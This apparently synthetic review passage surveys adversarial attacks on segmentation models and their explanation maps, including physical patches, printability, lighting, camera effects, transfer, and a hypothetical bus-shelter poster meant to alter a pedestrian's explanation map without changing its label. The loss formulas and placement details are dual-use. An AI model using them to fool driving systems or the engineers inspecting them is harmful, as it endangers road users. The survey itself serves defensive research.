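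If every row of the table uses the same images, the map-only attack removed at least half of the initial error on the drone images. The full attack, with all three terms, removed at least 11% on the drone images and at least 5% on the peaches. The true reductions may be far larger, and the pictured examples suggest that they sometimes were. But the peach averages are also consistent with most of the maps having barely changed. Gipiškis could settle this by publishing the same error for the unaltered images.

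The dissertation's experiments used only target maps that the same model had produced for real images of the same kind, so they do not fully support the abstract's claim that an attacker can generate "arbitrary explanations" for segmentation models. Dombrowski and colleagues, by contrast, made classifier maps display a line of text. It remains unknown whether a segmentation map can be made to show a shape that no real class would produce, or to go dark on a pedestrian and bright on one particular poster.

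### Small images, one kind of map and full access

The drone photographs were originally 6,000 by 4,000 pixels. To save memory, Gipiškis reduced them to 1,008 by 672 for training and to 432 by 288 for the attack on the maps. An object 100 pixels wide in the original is about 7 pixels wide at the smallest size. The segmentation also became less accurate, though the dissertation doesn't give a figure. The attack takes less computation on small images, but the maps aren't necessarily more fragile. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that fragility grows with the number of inputs. If so, a full-size photograph might be easier to manipulate for someone with enough computing power.

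In some cases the added noise became visible near the corners of the image, which Gipiškis accepts as invalidating the attack. The dissertation doesn't report how often this happened. The average image error corresponds to a typical change of less than one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but the average can be that small even when one corner is obviously damaged.

The attack's loss contains only the plain gradient map. Gipiškis also produced SmoothGrad maps, which average gradients over noisy copies of the image, but reports no attack on them. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on the plain gradient affect such maps less. The experiments also did not cover Seg-Grad-CAM or its variant Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM, which *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* proposes for medical images. Omitting these methods leaves a serious gap, since many developers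 use maps of the Grad-CAM type.

The optimiser also needs the model's weights. Attacks on classifiers don't always need them. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) introduced AttaXAI, which steers an explanation map towards a chosen target using only the maps and the output probabilities, and tested it on four models and five explanation methods. No one seems to have tried the same on a segmentation model. The attacker would have to keep thousands of pixel labels unchanged instead of one image label, and could well need many more queries.

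### Work since 2023

There appears to be no later published attack on the explanation map of a segmentation model. The closest of several related studies is *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), which attacks uncertainty maps, which show where a segmentation model is unsure of its labels. In the paper's example, the unattacked model segmented an object poorly, but its uncertainty map correctly marked the object's edges and the parts the model had missed. An attack that minimised the variance of the predictions lowered the uncertainty overall but worked less well at the edges. Pushing every pixel towards the background class lowered the uncertainty everywhere, but this is less useful for deceiving an engineer because it also wipes out the segmentation.

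Medical researchers have examined how stable the explanation maps of segmentation models are without an attack. *Safe Medical AI*, a project with publications in 2026, synthetically alters boundaries in chest X-rays and tests how Grad-CAM and related maps change. *Influence of contrast and texture based image modifications* found that the saliency maps of U-Nets for brain tissue shifted when the contrast or texture of the scans changed. Daylight and shadow also change contrast, so a difference between the maps for two photographs of the same street is weak evidence of an attack.

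*Evaluating the robustness of explainable AI in medical image recognition* (Lotto, Vascon and Roli, 2026) tested ten explanation methods on three medical datasets, using both deliberate attacks and natural noise. Many methods were unstable even under imperceptible changes to the image. Some were consistently robust against adversarial noise, but under natural noise the ranking depended on whether the maps were compared by the position of their bright regions or pixel by pixel. The models tested recognise images as a whole, so it is uncertain whether the robust methods would stay so when the map has to explain a chosen set of pixels.

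Transformers have received more attention as targets of output attacks. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) attacks SAM3, a model that segments whatever matches a short text prompt. Its loss lowers the model's confidence that the object is present, shrinks the masks, moves the remaining ones away from their original positions and disturbs the internal features. According to the paper, either the confidence or the mask can change without the other. An explanation attack on such a model would therefore have to preserve both, for every prompt that the engineer might try.

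*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) attacks the explanation maps of CLIP, a transformer-era model that matches whole images with text. The attack steers the maps towards chosen targets without changing CLIP's predictions, and it needs only partial access to the model. It works on several architectures, which makes a similar result for segmentation transformers more likely. However, CLIP does not label pixels, so the attack did not have to keep a pixel labelling unchanged.

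*Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) used maps of SAM2's internal attention to study an attack on the model, a predecessor of SAM3 that also handles video. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training so that a particular pattern, the trigger, later causes the model to fail. When the backdoor worked, attention concentrated on the trigger if it was present, and on object boundaries and textured areas if it was not. When an older backdoor method failed, the maps were almost identical with and without the trigger. The successful attack on the model's output was visible in the maps, so an attacker who expected someone to inspect them would have had to manipulate them as well.

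Attackers can also design a patch to draw a transformer's attention. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) adapts Attention-Fool, an attack on classifiers, to segmentation. One term in the attack's loss increases the patch's influence on the rest of the image in every attention layer, and another pushes the labels towards errors. An explanation map built from attention would probably turn bright at the patch, as the engineer's map does at the bus shelter. But this attack redirects attention in order to change the labels, and the patch exists only in the image file.

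## What do printing, light, viewpoint and the camera do to an adversarial pattern?

The designer of the bus-shelter poster has to print the pattern, hang it in daylight and wait for a vehicle to film it from an unknown distance and angle. Printing and daylight change the pattern's colours, distance removes its fine detail, and the camera's software alters what remains. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), early adversarial images could lose their effect under minor transformations, and some researchers concluded that physical attacks were not feasible. Attackers have since found ways round some of these losses, but they can't influence the model with detail that doesn't reach the camera's sensor.

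### Why physical attacks use patches

Nobody can print the faint, image-wide change of a digital attack onto a street, because much of it would fall on the sky, the road and passing cars. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) notes that a camera may also fail to capture very small changes. The change also has to line up with the photograph pixel by pixel, so it would stop matching once the camera moved. A whole-image attack can survive printing if the print replaces the scene. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered photographs, and photos of those prints still misled classifiers.

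Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, instead confined the change to one region and let it be as conspicuous as necessary. When they put a printed sticker on a table beside a banana, the classifier VGG-16 switched from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. They believe this works because a classifier has to give one label to a picture of several things, and a sufficiently striking patch determines that label. They therefore expected a segmentation model to label the patch as a toaster and the rest of the image as usual. A poster meant to alter a pedestrian's explanation map needs a wider influence, because the pedestrian's logits have to depend on the poster.

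### Optimising for many views at once

The attacker doesn't know where the camera will be. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), optimises one pattern for its average effect over many simulated views. Brown and colleagues adapted it to patches:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\ t\sim T,\ l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

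Here $p$ is the patch and $\hat y$ is the label the attacker wants. The operation $A$ transforms the patch by $t$, for instance by rotating or shrinking it, and pastes it into photograph $x$ at location $l$. At each step, the optimiser samples photographs, locations and transformations from the distributions $X$, $L$ and $T$, then adjusts the patch to raise the average log-probability of $\hat y$. Many attackers also sample changes in brightness, contrast and noise. For an explanation attack, the attacker would replace the log-probability with a measure of how closely the explanation map matches its target, and add a penalty for changed labels.

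Averaging favours patterns that work moderately well in all conditions. If frontal and oblique views are equally common, a pattern that succeeds in 60% of both averages better than one that succeeds in 90% of frontal views and 10% of oblique ones. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (Fendley, Lennon and colleagues, 2020) reports this trade-off for patches pasted into photographs for a classifier. Patches optimised over a wider range of rotations had a lower peak success rate but a higher average. The patch's location mattered much less.

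EOT prepares a pattern only for the conditions that the attacker simulates. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested whether simulating snow, rain, fog and other weather during training improves patches that hide cars from an overhead detector. They compared patches trained with and without these effects for three placements, each in normal and simulated bad weather. In all six comparisons, the patches trained without weather reduced the detector's confidence more, and Woo and Lee conclude that simulating weather doesn't necessarily help. In their table, however, the patches trained with weather lowered mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, more in all six comparisons. The evidence is therefore mixed, and it comes only from digital images with simulated weather.

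### Ink and paper

A printer can reproduce only a limited range of colours, called its gamut. Colours outside the gamut end up at its boundary, so two colours that differ in the file can look alike on paper. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the gamut of one printer and material by printing a chart of 216 colours, scanning it and comparing the scan with the requested colours. The median difference was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is just noticeable. Average colourfulness fell by 46%.

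Attackers usually deal with this through the non-printability score (NPS), a penalty that Sharif and colleagues introduced for printed eyeglass frames designed to fool face recognition. A common form adds up the distance from each pixel's colour $p_i$ to the nearest colour in a reference set $C$:

$$\text{NPS}(p)=\sum_i \min_{c\in C}\|p_i-c\|.$$

The score is zero if every pixel has a colour from the set. Attackers typically use a generic set, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a particular printer can produce the pattern. The score is also only one term in the loss, so the optimised pattern can still contain some unprintable colours if they make the attack stronger.

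Shrestha and colleagues instead restricted the patch to colours that their printer had produced. The median distance from the patch's colours to the nearest printable colour was 8.0 with an evenly spaced palette, chosen without measuring the printer, and zero with the measured palette. In simulation, this restriction strengthened the attack on some models and weakened it on others. The measured palette is more reliable than a generic one, but its colours were recorded by a scanner, and a camera in the street works under different light.

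Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, used image files to compare two patches meant to hide people from a detector, one designed with the NPS restriction and one without. The detector's average precision, which is lower when the attack is stronger, was 25.0% with the restricted patch and 44.6% with the unrestricted one. The unrestricted patch should have been at least as strong, but with only one patch of each kind, the gap may come from differences between training runs.

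### Sunlight, shade and gloss

The light that reaches the camera from a matt surface is roughly the surface's reflectance multiplied by the illumination. Suppose two neighbouring stripes on the poster reflect 20% and 80% of the light. In full sun the sensor records them as 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In shade with a quarter of the light, it records 0.05 and 0.2. The ratio between the stripes stays the same, so a longer exposure can restore most of the contrast.

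Gloss is more damaging because it adds the same amount of light to both stripes. If glare adds 0.5 in full sun, the stripes become 0.7 and 1.3. The sensor can't record more than 1, so the difference shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3, and no later correction can recover the clipped part. A shadow across half the poster adds a strong edge that isn't part of the design.

Attackers often model light by changing the brightness and contrast of the whole patch, which represents a cloudy day better than the edge of a shadow falling across the patch. Shrestha and colleagues also vary the gloss and reflectance of the printed material. They draw new values for these properties at every optimisation step, so the pattern can't depend on one exact appearance.

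The effect of sunlight on printed patches seems to vary with the scene. Woo and Lee printed patches on coated paper, put them on car roofs and filmed them from about 40 m above a side street and 60 m above a car park. They divided the detector's average confidence with the patch by its average confidence without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. On the side street, the ratio was 0.251 in sun and 0.255 in shade for one car, and 0.285 in sun and 0.197 in shade for another. In the car park, one pair of tests gave 0.509 in sun and 0.208 in shade. Glare from the coated paper could explain the weaker results in sun, but Woo and Lee did not test this. Part of each reduction may also come from covering the roof, because a random patch placed on the roof in image files lowered the detector's confidence by 29%.

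### How much detail survives distance?

An object of width $L$ at distance $d$ spans $fL/d$ pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. The virtual camera in the decal study has a focal length of 711 pixels and produces images 1,280 pixels wide. A poster 1.2 m wide and facing the camera would span 85 pixels at 10 m and 21 at 40 m. From 60 degrees to one side, it would appear half as wide. A program can simulate this geometry accurately because a flat poster's outline changes predictably with viewpoint, but it can't restore the detail lost when the poster covers fewer pixels.

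Shrestha and colleagues express this loss as the number of texels per image pixel. A texel is one pixel of the patch's design. For a patch with $R$ texels along a side of $s$ metres, seen in an image where each pixel covers $g$ metres, the number is

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}.$$

Their decal has 256 texels along each 2.0 m side. At 0.056 m per pixel, which for their camera corresponds to a height of about 40 m, each side spans 2.0/0.056, or about 36, pixels, and $\rho$ is 256 × 0.056/2.0, or 7.17. The design file's 65,536 texels are reduced to about 1,280 pixels in the image, each of which averages about 51 texels.

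If the decal had alternating black and white stripes one texel wide, each pixel would average about seven of them. The pixel values would all lie between 0.44 and 0.56, a nearly uniform grey. Even with perfect optics, a camera needs at least one pixel per stripe, so the finest pattern it could reliably record at this distance has stripes 5.6 cm wide.

Shrestha and colleagues blur the patch before pasting it into each training image, to stop the optimiser from relying on finer detail. They set the amount of blur from $\rho$. In their simulations, the attack's success rate against one segmentation model still dropped with distance, from 69% at 19–30 m to 4% at 50–63 m.

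Fendley and colleagues found that size also affects attacks on classifiers, with success dropping steeply once the patch's side was less than 30% of the image's edge. At 10 m, the 1.2 m poster takes up about 7% of the image's width. The 30% figure may not apply to an explanation attack, because the classifier attacks had to force a particular wrong label for the whole image, which is probably harder than influencing the model's output for one nearby pedestrian.

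### Patterns made of larger pieces

If distance erases fine detail, an attacker can build the pattern from larger areas of uniform colour. Bagley and colleagues did this with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. At each optimisation step, SLIC divides the patch into regions and gives each region its average colour. The attack then adjusts the colours and the boundaries. Blurring also produces a smooth pattern, but SLIC keeps the edges between regions sharp.

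In image files, the clustered patches reduced the person detector's average precision to 22.2% and 16.3%, compared with 25.0% for an established patch without clustering and 92.2% for random noise. Clustering a finished patch gave no benefit, so the regions have to be part of the optimisation from the start. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 regions were ineffective.

For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues attached a screen to life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, which let them switch patches without moving anything. They filmed the cut-outs in a laboratory with controlled lighting, from 2 to 9 m away and from up to 45 degrees to either side. Their baselines were a black screen and random noise. The clustered patches outperformed the established one at most distances and angles. All the optimised patches tended to weaken with distance, but erratically, with large spikes in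 some tests.

The results support using coarser patterns, but the clustered patches were already stronger in image files, so resistance to distance may not be the whole reason for the improvement. A screen also produces its own light and avoids the limits of ink and paper. Physical results against detectors other than the one used for training were "not good enough to be reported".

Clustering can't remove the resolution limit. The stronger patch had 3,600 regions, almost three for every pixel the 2 m decal covers at 40 m. If an attack on a segmentation model also needed about 1,000 regions, the decal's 1,280 pixels would barely be enough. At 80 m, the decal would cover only 320 pixels. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

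### Inside the camera

Light from the poster still has to pass through a lens, which spreads each point over neighbouring pixels. Movement during the exposure blurs the image further. The sensor then adds random noise, which harms small features more than large ones. If the noise in each pixel is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.02, the average over a region of 25 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.004. Attackers encourage larger, smoother features with a total variation penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

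$$\text{TV}(p)=\sum_{u}\sqrt{a_u^2+b_u^2}.$$

Here $a_u$ is the difference in colour between pixel $u$ and the next pixel across, and $b_u$ is the same difference for the next pixel down. Bagley and colleagues found almost no difference in image files between clustered patches trained with and without this penalty. Smoothing therefore seems to do little to weaken these patches in image files, perhaps because the clustering already removes most of the fine variation.

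Software turns the sensor's readings into an image. Most colour sensors measure only red, green or blue at each pixel, and the software estimates the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. It then adjusts the white balance and tone, reduces noise and often sharpens edges. JPEG compression discards fine variation within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. These steps are therefore especially likely to alter patterns of small, differently coloured spots.

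Optics and image processing vary between cameras. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) notes that earlier physical attacks assumed adversarial patterns couldn't affect the capture process, and that other researchers had proposed image processing as a defence. The paper includes the camera's optics and processing in the attack and reports high success rates. It also uses slight differences between cameras to target one type. An attacker who knows the camera could therefore benefit from its processing, but a pattern designed for one camera may fail on another. Woo and Lee cite work by Wei and colleagues in which differences between cameras strongly affected an attack's stability.

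Including several cameras in the EOT samples would address this, but the attacker would need to model each camera's processing. Guesmi and colleagues' example of EOT sampling includes noise, brightness and contrast, but not colour reconstruction or compression, so a pattern that survives these simulated changes could still fail on a real camera.

Finally, software resizes the image to suit the model. Woo and Lee shrink theirs to 256 by 256 pixels after pasting in the patch, so their optimiser accounts for the lost detail. Resizing can undo the advantage of a better camera. A decal 36 pixels wide in the original drone photograph would be less than 3 pixels wide at the scale Gipiškis used to attack the maps of such photographs.

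## How well do physical attacks on segmentation outputs work?

Most attempts to fool a segmentation model with a printed pattern captured by a camera have targeted the model's labels, not its explanation maps. The most complete series of experiments comes from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, a January 2022 conference paper, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested patches in image files, on simulated billboards and on a printed poster outdoors. In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022), Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues added attacks with two patches and attacks on chosen classes.

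This work is dated in one respect, because all its models are convolutional networks. ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet are fast enough to use in a moving car, and PSPNet is a slower model that Nesti and colleagues included for comparison. Later studies cover transformers, but few of them test physical attacks.

### Patches pasted into street photographs

Attacks usually cause errors by raising the cross-entropy loss, which for one pixel is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Most of the gradient comes from pixels where the attack has already succeeded, because the derivative of this loss with respect to the correct class's logit has size $1-p$. A pixel with $p=0.9$, which the model still labels correctly, contributes 0.1, while a pixel with $p=0.01$, which is already wrong, contributes 0.99.

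Nesti and colleagues met this problem in preliminary tests. They split the pixels outside the patch into those still labelled correctly and those already wrong, scaled the gradient of each group to length 1, and mixed the two:

$$\gamma\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{right}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{right}}\|}+(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{wrong}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{wrong}}\|}.$$

In the version used for the main results, $\gamma$ is the share of pixels outside the patch that are still classified correctly, so the optimiser starts by creating new errors and gradually shifts to reinforcing existing ones. On ICNet, the new loss levelled off after about 25 passes through the training images, while the standard losses were still improving slowly after 200.

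They optimised each patch on 250 Cityscapes photographs and tested it on 500 others, placing it at or near the centre. The table gives the mean IoU over all classes (mIoU) for the smallest and largest patches. A lower score means a stronger attack.

| Model | Share of image covered | No patch | Random patch | Optimised with EOT | Optimised without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 2.1% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
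| ICNet | 8.6% | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| BiSeNet | 2.1% | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| BiSeNet | 8.6% | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| DDRNet | 2.1% | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| DDRNet | 8.6% | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| PSPNet | 2.1% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| PSPNet | 8.6% | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The patches made without EOT lowered the scores most because they only had to work in one position. Random patches also lowered the scores, but mainly by hiding part of the scene. When Rossolini and colleagues excluded the covered pixels from the calculation, ICNet's score with the large random patch rose from 0.60 to 0.75, while its score with the large optimised patch was 0.43. Splitting the same area between two optimised patches reduced the score to 0.21, compared with 0.68 for two random patches.

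In all these attacks, any error counted as a success. Rossolini and colleagues also tried to make models label pedestrians as part of their surroundings without changing any other label. An explanation attack faces a similar constraint. When they designed patches separately for each photograph, DDRNet's IoU for pedestrians fell from 0.65 to 0.26 on average. When they used one design for every photograph, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.88, while ICNet's fell from 0.76 to 0.73 and BiSeNet's from 0.85 to 0.70. The bus-shelter poster is an intermediate case, because one pattern has to work in many views of the same street.

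### Billboards in a driving simulator

Nesti and colleagues next put billboards in three places in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each patch measured 7.5 by 3.75 m. The simulator drew it as part of the scene, so its apparent shape and size changed with the car's position. They had first retrained the models on simulated images, which look different from Cityscapes photographs.

They also introduced a scene-specific attack for someone who knows where the billboard stands. Standard EOT samples many positions and sizes that the real billboard could never have. The scene-specific attack instead calculates where each point of the billboard appears in each training image:

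$$p_{\text{image}}\sim K\,T_{\text{world}\to\text{camera}}\,T_{\text{billboard}\to\text{world}}\,p_{\text{billboard}}.$$

The first transformation converts a point on the billboard into a position in the town, and the second converts that into a position relative to the camera. The matrix $K$ describes the camera, and dividing by depth gives the pixel. The patch then has the right perspective in every training image, but the attacker needs an accurate digital model of the street.

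| Model | Scene | No patch | Random patch | Without EOT | With EOT | Scene-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| ICNet | 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| ICNet | 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| BiSeNet | 1 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| BiSeNet | 2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| BiSeNet | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
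| DDRNet | 1 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| DDRNet | 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| DDRNet | 3 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Patches optimised without EOT lost almost all their effect in CARLA. Compared with random patches, they lowered mIoU by an average of 0.004 there, whereas the smallest such patches had lowered it by 0.19 on Cityscapes for the same three models. With EOT, the average reduction was 0.13 on Cityscapes and 0.05 in CARLA. These figures only roughly measure the drop in effect, because the scenes differ, the retrained models often started from lower scores, and the billboard's size in the image varied. But CARLA leaves out ink, changing daylight and camera noise, so an attack can lose much of its effect even without them.

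By mIoU, the scene-specific attack beat EOT in four of the nine combinations of scene and network that Nesti and colleagues tested, tied in four and did worse in one, although they write that it was better in almost all of them. Rossolini and colleagues give stronger evidence that the scene-specific attack is better. With two billboards in each scene, it beat EOT in all nine comparisons, lowering mIoU by 0.07 on average, while EOT lowered it by 0.01. Accurate placement may matter more when two patches have to work together.

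### A poster in the street

For the outdoor test, the Pisa group optimised a patch against ICNet using EOT and 1,000 photographs taken from a car in their city. They printed it as a 1 by 2 m poster and filmed it from the dashboard. The optimised poster changed the labels over a substantial area, while a random poster of the same size did not. Labels far from the poster stayed the same, and the effect grew as the car approached.

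This test has no mIoU because nobody had marked the correct labels on the photographs, as Nesti and colleagues explain in *Supplementary material for the paper “Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation”*. Rossolini and colleagues instead covered the poster in each frame with white pixels, ran ICNet again, and counted the pixels outside the poster whose labels changed. In the earlier frames, when the car was further away, the share of changed pixels was under 15%.

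An error within that limit could still be serious, since a pedestrian 60 pixels wide and 160 tall fills less than 0.5% of a Cityscapes image. The measure also lacks a matching control. A poster printed with a random pattern would also differ from a white rectangle, and Rossolini and colleagues don't report how many labels that difference alone would change.

Nesti and colleagues conclude that the weak results outside image files call the practical relevance of such attacks into question. But in their supplement they note that cost limited them to a poster smaller than billboards that could legally stand beside a road, and that the attack "could represent an actual threat".

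The second view is hard to reject because the poster had only one fourteenth of the simulated billboard's area. In a 2,048-pixel-wide image from CARLA's default camera, which has a 90-degree field of view, a poster 2 m wide would span 68 pixels at 30 m and cover about 0.1% of the image. The car would have to come within 7 m for the poster to appear as large as the smallest Cityscapes patch. The supplement also shows that the optimisation gave no weight to the penalty for unprintable colours, and the group hadn't yet been able to try the scene-specific attack outdoors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one small poster doesn't disrupt the labelling of a whole street, but weak evidence about a large billboard or a pattern fitted to its location.

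### Patches on models they were not designed for

An attacker may not know which segmentation model a vehicle uses. Nesti and colleagues report in their supplement that, compared with random patches, medium-sized patches on Cityscapes lowered mIoU by an average of 0.28 on the model they were optimised for and 0.05 on the other three.

Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, found even less transfer. They optimised one patch of 200 by 200 pixels, about 2% of the image, for each of seven models, including the transformer SegFormer, and tested every patch on every model. The last column of the table shows the lowest mIoU caused by any patch designed for a different model.

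| Model | Random patch | Its own patch | Strongest patch from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 0.8996 | 0.7914 | 0.8982 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.8619 | 0.7316 | 0.8613 |
| PIDNet-S | 0.8652 | 0.7791 | 0.8629 |
| ICNet | 0.6555 | 0.6204 | 0.6538 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.7110 | 0.6505 | 0.7115 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.6844 | 0.2991 | 0.6844 |
| SegFormer | 0.8118 | 0.4491 | 0.8097 |

No patch lowered another model's score by more than 0.0023 compared with a random patch. Transfer failed even between the three PIDNet models, which differ mainly in size. The experiment was entirely digital, and its conditions were easier than those on a street. Shekhar and colleagues rescaled, cropped and flipped the photographs during optimisation but pasted the patch unaltered into the centre each time. A printed patch would change in size, angle and colour along with the rest of the scene.

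Transfer between models is possible, however. *OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) optimised one patch of the same size against PIDNet-S and SegFormer together. The training encouraged the two models' gradients to point in similar directions, and the patch was placed where SegFormer was least certain of its labels. On four models not used in the optimisation, mIoU fell by 0.12 for PIDNet-M, 0.15 for PIDNet-L, 0.06 for BiSeNetV1 and 0.08 for BiSeNetV2, again compared with random patches.

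Aggarwal and colleagues' evidence supports their claim that the patch works on convolutional networks without access to the target's parameters. They make the same claim for transformers, but the only transformer they tested was the SegFormer they had optimised the patch against. The two largest reductions were also on relatives of PIDNet-S. They simulated changes in scale, rotation and position, but say that physical experiments are still needed.

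### Physical tests on newer kinds of model

There is little physical evidence on transformers or on promptable models, which segment whatever the user specifies. The most relevant test is by Shrestha and colleagues. Their simulations included SegFormer and the text-prompted model CLIPSeg, and they detected no transfer of the attack to printed decals.

Most published attacks on SAM and SAM2, which take points or boxes as prompts, alter image files. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) divides earlier attacks on SAM into those that compute a new perturbation for each image and those that use one perturbation for many images. Both kinds change the pixels after capture, and the changes are too faint to notice, so their success is weak evidence about whether a poster placed in the scene would work.

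### Chalk marks on a road

An experiment from May 2026 suggests that a physical copy of an attack doesn't always have to be precise. It tested a related task, online map construction, in which a model turns the views from a car's cameras into an overhead plan of lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. The model outputs lines rather than a label for every pixel. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to search for realistic changes to a scene, such as shadows or wet patches, that would mislead the map model MapTR. In image files, the attack removed 57.7% of the detected boundaries, compared with 19.2% for an adversarial patch at the roadside.

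For the physical test, the team filmed a closed university road from a car and computed two altered versions of the view, one meant to remove road elements from the map and the other to add false ones. Two members then copied the main shapes onto the asphalt in chalk, without trying to match texture, colour or soft edges, and drove along the road again.

The chalk attacks reproduced only part of the effect of their digital versions. The digital removal attack erased every road element from the map, while the chalk version erased the central divider but left both road boundaries. In the other attack, the digital version filled the map with false boundaries, while the chalk version produced a false pedestrian crossing around the car and a fragment of a boundary on the right.

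Wang and colleagues call this a feasibility test, and it can't support more than that. They give no success rate over repeated passes and describe no control pass over unrelated chalk marks. That control matters because white lines on asphalt resemble road markings, so almost any drawing might produce a false crossing. MapTR also makes many mistakes without an attack, missing at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unaltered test samples. They also describe the lighting inconsistently, saying both that they filmed in the same lighting window and that the time of day differed.

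The effect is still plausible, because broad shapes like these stay visible from farther away than fine detail does. The chalk also lay across the road directly in front of the car, where it filled far more of the image than a distant poster would.

### Why the results differ

Much of the variation in the attacks' effect comes from how much of the image the patch covers. In the Cityscapes tests, increasing the patch from 2.1% to 8.6% of the image roughly doubled the reduction in mIoU on ICNet, BiSeNet and PSPNet, and more than doubled it on DDRNet. Larger billboards also worked better in all three CARLA scenes. The design's resolution mattered too, since very coarse designs gave the optimiser too little freedom and very fine ones contained detail smaller than an image pixel. Nesti and colleagues argue that the best ratio is one design pixel per image pixel, which a moving car sees at only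 one distance.

A poster fills more of the frame as the camera gets closer, so the apparent strength of an attack depends on which frames the researchers count. The same poster would look much more dangerous in a few selected close-ups than in an average over the whole approach, which would include many frames where the poster is tiny.

The choice of model matters at least as much. With the smallest patch and EOT, PSPNet lost 0.34 and DDRNet lost 0.08. Shekhar and colleagues observed that errors in convolutional networks stayed near the patch, while SegFormer spread "building" labels over distant sky and vegetation. They attribute this to the transformer's attention, which connects all parts of the image. But patches also ruined PSPNet's labelling across the whole image, even though it is a convolutional network, possibly because it pools information from the entire scene. How widely a model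 gathers context may therefore predict how far errors spread better than whether it is a transformer.

Attacks on similar models can have different results. With patches covering about 2% of the image, Rossolini and colleagues reduced ICNet's mIoU by 0.14 and Shekhar and colleagues by only 0.035. The two groups used different losses, different patch shapes and separately trained copies of ICNet, so the cause of the gap is unclear from these results.

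Results on object detectors are often more favourable to the attacker. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success with printed patches in real scenes. A detector outputs one box with a confidence score for a car, and the attacker may only need to push that score below a threshold. To hide the same car from a segmentation model, the patch has to change hundreds or thousands of pixel labels. Success isn't assured with detectors either. According to Shrestha and colleagues, Woo and Lee found a large gap between digital and physical effectiveness.

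These patches cause errors only in their surroundings, which limits an attacker who wants to disrupt a whole street. This matters less at the bus shelter, where the pedestrian stands only a couple of metres from the poster. The attack is still difficult there because the poster has to influence the pedestrian's explanation map without changing the label, and all these patches were optimised to change labels.

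## Have physical objects been shown to change explanation maps?

The closest experiments have not shown that a physical object can change a segmentation model's explanation map. To show this, researchers would have to photograph a scene with the adversarial object and again with a harmless object of the same size, then find that the model's explanation maps for the two photographs differ while its labels stay the same. Some researchers have tried to change explanation maps, but they pasted their patterns into image files. Others have printed patterns but measured only the model's predictions. One team printed its patterns and also computed maps for a segmentation model, but the maps came from rendered images, and the team used its photographs to test an object detector.

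### A patch that stays dark in Grad-CAM

When an adversarial patch changes a classifier's label, the Grad-CAM map for the wrong label is usually bright at the patch, so anyone who checks the map can find the cause. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, designed patches that change the label and also stay dark in the map. For a photograph $\tilde x$ that contains the patch, they minimised

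$$\ell_{ce}(\tilde x;t)+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\hat G^{\,t}_{ij}(\tilde x).$$

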